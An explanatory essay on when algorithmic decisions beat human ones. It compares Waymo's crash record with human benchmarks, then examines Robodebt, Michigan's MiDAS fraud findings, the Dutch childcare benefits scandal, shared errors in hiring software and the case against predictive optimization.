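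Replacing one driver cannot prevent all rear-end crashes, because being hit from behind depends largely on the driver behind. In Waymo's figures, rear-end crashes make up about half of the remaining injury crashes. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, found the same pattern across all the American companies that report driverless-vehicle crashes. In the more serious rear-end crashes, other vehicles hit the driverless one about eight times as often as it hit them.

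### How much the benchmark matters

The two human benchmarks for San Francisco differ by about a factor of five. Teoh and colleagues count 1.27 injury crashes per million miles for human drivers, while Waymo uses 6.71. Waymo raises the human figure to allow for unreported injuries and adjusts it to match the parts of the city where its cars drive most. Both adjustments are reasonable, but the higher benchmark makes any fleet look safer.

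Across all cities, Teoh and colleagues nevertheless find almost the same reduction in injury crashes per mile as Waymo does, 81% compared with 82%. This is partly because Waymo also counts more of its own crashes, 0.67 per million miles instead of 0.28. Comparing Waymo's higher count for its cars with the lower benchmark for people, 1.49, would be unfair to Waymo, but it would still show a 55% reduction. The periods and cities differ, so this is only a rough check, but it suggests that the choice of benchmark does not explain the whole result.

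Teoh and colleagues also relied on accounts that the companies wrote. When Jang had a language model classify similar accounts, its classifications tended to follow the companies' framing. Recorded contact points showed 26 crashes in which the automated vehicle had hit the other vehicle, but the model identified only seven of them. Human readers may be harder to mislead, and Teoh and colleagues counted every doubtful case as a crash, which biases their result against Waymo.

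About half of the Waymo cars in the study's crashes were empty, which partly explains why so few people were hurt. An empty car still protects people if it replaces an occupied one, but not if it adds traffic.

None of Waymo's crashes in the study killed anyone, but this is weak evidence that its cars are less deadly than human drivers. Human drivers had about 0.022 fatal crashes per million miles, or 1.1 per 50 million. A fleet with the same rate would have about a one-in-three chance of having no fatal crashes in 50 million miles. Waymo's larger data set shows 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths, which is better evidence, though it comes from the company.

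Teoh and colleagues add that a car can have fewer crashes than human drivers and still not be "safe". The human average includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers, so it is a lower standard than a careful driver would be. But if driverless taxis replace a typical mix of drivers, the average is the right comparison for the weak claim that algorithms make fewer errors than the people who would otherwise decide.

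### Why driving suits automation

A driverless car has to predict what will happen in the next few seconds, so its predictions can soon be checked, whereas a bank may wait years to learn whether a borrower repays. Driving also provides an enormous number of similar decisions to learn from. Engineers can replay a recorded situation in a simulator to test a different manoeuvre, but a court cannot replay a defendant's case to see how a different decision would have turned out.

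People also largely agree on the goal of driving, which is to arrive without hitting anyone. They may disagree about how fast a cautious car should go, but that dispute is much smaller than the one over what makes a bail decision fair.

A driverless car can often slow down or stop when its predictions are uncertain. Jang found that in sideswipes between vehicles travelling in the same direction, the driverless vehicle was stationary in 65% of cases, compared with 6% for human-driven vehicles. Some of those driverless vehicles may have been taxis waiting for passengers. Waymo also has remote staff who can assist a car, so even this service still involves people.

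### One fault in thousands of cars

These advantages are weakest in situations that are rare or unlike the training data. In November 2026, California barred Waymo's robotaxis from freeways because they kept entering active construction zones, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. In one case, three robotaxis drove into the same closure. Earlier faults involved flooded streets, a power outage and stopped school buses. Scripps News' *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* cites a CNN analysis that found hundreds of incidents in which robotaxis reportedly made dangerous manoeuvres or struggled with obstacles that people handle by instinct. Waymo called these incidents largely isolated.

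These reports are consistent with the crash figures. Waymo said that the events behind its recall over closed freeway lanes caused no collisions or injuries, and a list of incidents doesn't provide a rate to compare with that of human drivers. But the favourable comparisons exclude freeways, so they are not evidence that the cars are safer there.

A flaw in shared software can affect every car that uses it, whereas a human driver who misreads a row of cones makes one mistake. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports that Waymo recalled its entire fleet of 4,488 vehicles because its cars had entered closed freeway lanes and failed to stay stopped for police hand signals.

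Shared software also lets the company correct every car at once, whereas each new human driver has to learn the same lesson separately, but this helps only if the correction works. Waymo updated its cars in late 2025 to stop them from passing school buses with flashing lights. According to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, regulators are investigating because most of the incidents came after the company said the update was complete. Waymo says it has received no citations for such incidents since March 2026.

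### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme used a much simpler algorithm. From 2015, the Department of Human Services tried to recover overpayments from people who had received welfare benefits since 2010–11. Recipients had to report their income every fortnight, while the tax office had a total for the year. The department used a method called income averaging, which divided the annual total by 26, and compared the result with what each person had reported.

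Suppose a benefit pays A$500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100. Someone earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, a total of A$26,000, and spends the other half on the benefit with no earnings. Averaging her income over 26 fortnights attributes A$1,000 to every fortnight, including the 13 on benefit. The software then calculates that she was entitled to only A$50 a fortnight and owes 13 × A$450 = A$5,850, although she owes nothing because she had no earnings in those 13 fortnights.

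Now compare her with someone who earned the same amount while on benefit and hid it.

| | Honest claimant | Claimant who hid earnings |
|---|---|---|
| Earnings in each fortnight on benefit | A$0 | A$2,000 |
| Earnings in each other fortnight | A$2,000 | A$0 |
| Annual total in the tax records | A$26,000 | A$26,000 |
| Real debt | A$0 | A$6,500 |
| Debt according to averaging | A$5,850 | A$5,850 |

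The two have the same annual total, so no method that uses only that total can tell them apart, however much computing power it has. Payslips would have helped. Averaging assumes stable earnings throughout the year, according to an article in The Conversation by an academic who wrote an expert report for the Royal Commission into the scheme. Many people on benefits did not have stable earnings. Students were especially likely to get a wrong result because the academic and tax years do not coincide.

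Before Robodebt, the department also matched tax and benefit records, but staff investigated the discrepancies and could ask employers for pay records. Robodebt removed most of this work. Recipients had to explain discrepancies themselves, sometimes for jobs they had left years earlier, and if they could not, the department used the average. The number of reviews reportedly rose from about 20,000 a year to as many as 20,000 a week.

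Mortgage Business reports that the scheme raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, about A$4,000 each. ACS, the professional body for Australian computing, says 526,000 people received debt notices. The counts may differ because not every notice relied on averaging.

Evidence of the fault was available early. APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), an overview by Australia's financial regulator, notes that the scheme faced heavy public criticism by the end of 2016. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* reports that a tribunal repeatedly ruled against averaging in individual cases. But the government continued the scheme until November 2019, when it conceded in the Federal Court that a debt calculated this way was invalid. It later refunded the money, paid A$112 million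 to settle a class action and in 2025 agreed to pay a further A$475 million.

The Royal Commission's July 2023 report called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal", a passage that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese quoted in *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*. The commission had heard from mothers whose children had died by suicide after receiving debt notices.

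The software divided correctly and avoided noise by applying the same rule to every claimant. The problem was that people had chosen to use the average as proof of a debt, make recipients disprove it, and carry on after the tribunal's rulings. In IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk*, the lawyer Raymond Sun sums up the commission's main message as "There should have been a human in the loop". That is true if the person could obtain payslips and cancel a debt, but an official who had only the annual total and instructions to average it would have sent the same letters, though more slowly.

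### Fraud findings in Michigan

Michigan's unemployment agency made similar errors with MiDAS, a computer system it introduced in October 2013. MiDAS compared workers' claims with employers' records and flagged discrepancies as possible fraud. A federal appeals court later said the system could spread a worker's quarterly earnings evenly over the weeks of the quarter, which is the same error as Robodebt's but over a shorter period.

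The system then sent the worker a short questionnaire, often through an online account that people no longer checked after they stopped claiming benefits. If no answer came within ten days, the system could automatically issue a finding of fraud. The worker then had to repay the benefits plus a penalty of up to four times that amount, and the state could take the money from wages and tax refunds.

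The software found the discrepancies and issued the fraud findings, but people had decided that a discrepancy and a failure to answer a message were enough to prove fraud. Proving fraud normally requires evidence that someone meant to deceive, and not answering a message is poor evidence of that. The state later reviewed the cases and concluded that many of the findings were wrong.

| How the agency reached its finding of fraud | Cases | Share that were wrong |
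|---|---|---|
| By computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| With some human involvement | 22,589 | 44% |

Human involvement may have prevented some errors, although the two groups of cases could also have differed in other ways. Even with human involvement, the 44% error rate was unacceptable for accusations of fraud. The agency stopped issuing fully automatic findings in 2015, and the state agreed in 2022 to pay $20 million to settle a lawsuit.

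### Childcare benefits in the Netherlands

People had a larger role in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal. From 2013, the tax authority used a risk model to score applications and sent those with the highest scores to officials for checking. The model learned from past cases, and its inputs included whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. In 2020 the Dutch data protection authority found this use of nationality unlawful and discriminatory.

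The model chose whom to check but did not set the penalty. Officials applied the law so strictly that parents who could not document a small part of their own contribution to childcare costs might have to repay a whole year's benefit. A family that had received €10,000 and could not account for €200 would have owed 50 times the missing amount. The highest administrative court accepted this approach until 2019.

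In December 2020, a parliamentary committee called the result "unprecedented injustice". It criticised ministers, parliament, the tax authority and the courts, and the government resigned the following month. Officials initially estimated that about 26,000 parents had been wrongly accused, and later counts were higher.

Without the model, the same rule would still have ruined many of the families who came under suspicion, though they might have been different families. If the rule had been fairer, a biased model would still have wasted people's time and treated foreigners unequally, but a missing receipt would not have cost a family €10,000. Anyone who investigates such a failure therefore has to examine how people were selected separately from what happened to them afterwards.

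### When everyone uses the same system

In each of the three benefit schemes, a government agency applied the same faulty procedure to everybody. Private organisations can unintentionally create a similar problem by buying the same software.

Suppose a suitable applicant applies to ten employers, each of which wrongly rejects such applicants with a probability of 0.3. If the employers' errors are independent, the probability that all ten reject her is

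0.3¹⁰ ≈ 0.000006

or about 6 in a million. If all ten use the same system and it gives the same answer every time, the probability is 0.3. On average, an applicant gets three wrongful rejections in both cases. With a shared system, however, 30% of suitable applicants get ten and the rest get none.

No employer can discover this from its own records, which show a 30% error rate either way. Someone would have to follow the same applicants across employers.

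Human managers' errors are unlikely to be completely independent, because managers read the same CVs and may share the same prejudices. Suppose that half of the suitable applicants face a 10% chance of rejection from each manager and the other half face 50%. The average is still 30%, but the chance that all ten managers reject an applicant is about 490 in a million, some 80 times as high as with independent errors. This is still far below the 30% chance when all ten employers use one system. If five employers use one system and the other five decide independently, the chance is 0.3⁶, or about 730 in a million, which is about 120 times as high as when all ten decide independently.

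*Picking on the Same Person* (2022) calls the pattern outcome homogenisation and measures it by comparing how often all the systems fail the same person with how often they would if their errors were independent. In its experiments, systems trained on the same data produced more homogeneous outcomes. Two employers who buy from different suppliers can therefore still make the same errors if the suppliers trained their products on similar data.

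### A better tool that makes everyone worse off

Shared errors can also harm the employers. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) show in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* that firms may end up with worse employees overall when they all adopt the same algorithm, even if it is more accurate than their own staff.

In a simple example, two firms each hire one of three applicants, one excellent and two equally ordinary. A coin toss determines which firm chooses first. A program ranks the excellent applicant first 60% of the time, and a manager does so 50% of the time. When either ranks her lower, she is equally likely to come second or third.

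If both firms use the program, they hire the applicants it ranks first and second, so one of them gets the excellent applicant 60% + 20% = 80% of the time. If both use their own managers, the first firm hires her 50% of the time. When it doesn't, the second manager chooses between her and one ordinary applicant, and prefers her 50% + 25%/2 = 62.5% of the time. One of the two firms therefore hires her 50% + (50% × 62.5%), or about 81%, of the time. Using managers gives a slightly better result because the second manager can correct the first one's error, which consulting the same ranking again can't do.

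The table gives the chance that a particular firm hires the excellent applicant.

| | Other firm uses the program | Other firm uses its manager |
|---|---|---|
| This firm uses the program | 40% | 47.5% |
| This firm uses its manager | 37.5% | 40.6% |

Each firm has a better chance with the program, whatever the other firm does. But when both adopt it, each has a 40% chance, compared with 40.6% if neither did. Neither firm has made a mistake given its own options, and neither can fix the problem alone.

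The loss in this example is tiny, and it would vanish if the program were much better than the managers. If the program ranked the excellent applicant first 70% of the time, sharing it would get her hired 85% of the time, more often than the managers would hire her. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) sets a limit on how much total welfare a hiring market can lose, and concludes that monoculture, the use of one algorithm by many firms, does not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare in markets that fit its model.

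However, individuals can be harmed even when total welfare does not fall. If employers hire an equally good applicant instead of the one all ten rejected, they lose nothing, but the rejected applicant still has no job. Employers could reduce this risk by using different tools from one another or by reconsidering a few rejected applicants chosen at random, but they would have little reason to pay for this.

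### The case against deciding by prediction

Wang, Kapoor, Barocas and Narayanan make a more general objection in *Against Predictive Optimization* (2023). They use the term "predictive optimization" for systems that use machine learning to predict what individuals will do or experience, and make decisions about them based on those predictions. The term covers scores for bail, hiring and child welfare, but not Robodebt, which estimated past income and used no machine learning.

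The paper argues that seven faults recur in such systems and that they result from the approach itself, not careless engineering. Earlier sections covered most of them, such as proxies that differ from what people care about. One could reply that human decisions have many of the same faults, so the table shows how far each one also applies to an official who decides by experience.

| Fault of predictive systems | Does it apply to an official? |
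|---|---|
| Accurate predictions may not lead to good decisions | Yes. She may also pick the people at highest risk instead of those she could help most |
| The target differs from what people care about | Less. She can weigh several aims, though perhaps inconsistently |
| The training data differ from the cases in use | Yes. Her experience also comes from other times and places |
| Social outcomes are hard to predict | Yes. She usually predicts them no better than a formula |
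| Performance differs between groups, and technical fixes cannot cure this | Yes. It is also harder to measure |
| People cannot effectively contest the decision | Partly. She can listen to an objection, but may not know her own reasons |
| People change their behaviour to get a better score | Yes, though officials differ, so there is no single score to aim for |

The reply therefore works against anyone who assumes that decisions would improve without the software, but it is a weaker defence of any particular system. Wang and colleagues put the burden of proof on the people who want to use a system, and evidence that officials err does not show that the system errs less. As with driverless cars, shared software can also repeat the same mistake everywhere it is used.

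Besides relying on a model or an unaided official, an agency can base decisions on what people have already done, give help to everyone in a poor district, or hold a lottery among those who qualify. Each of these has drawbacks. A lottery for tutoring, for example, would waste some places on pupils who gain little. Whether a prediction is worth using depends on how much better it works than these alternatives and on what happens to the people for whom it is wrong.
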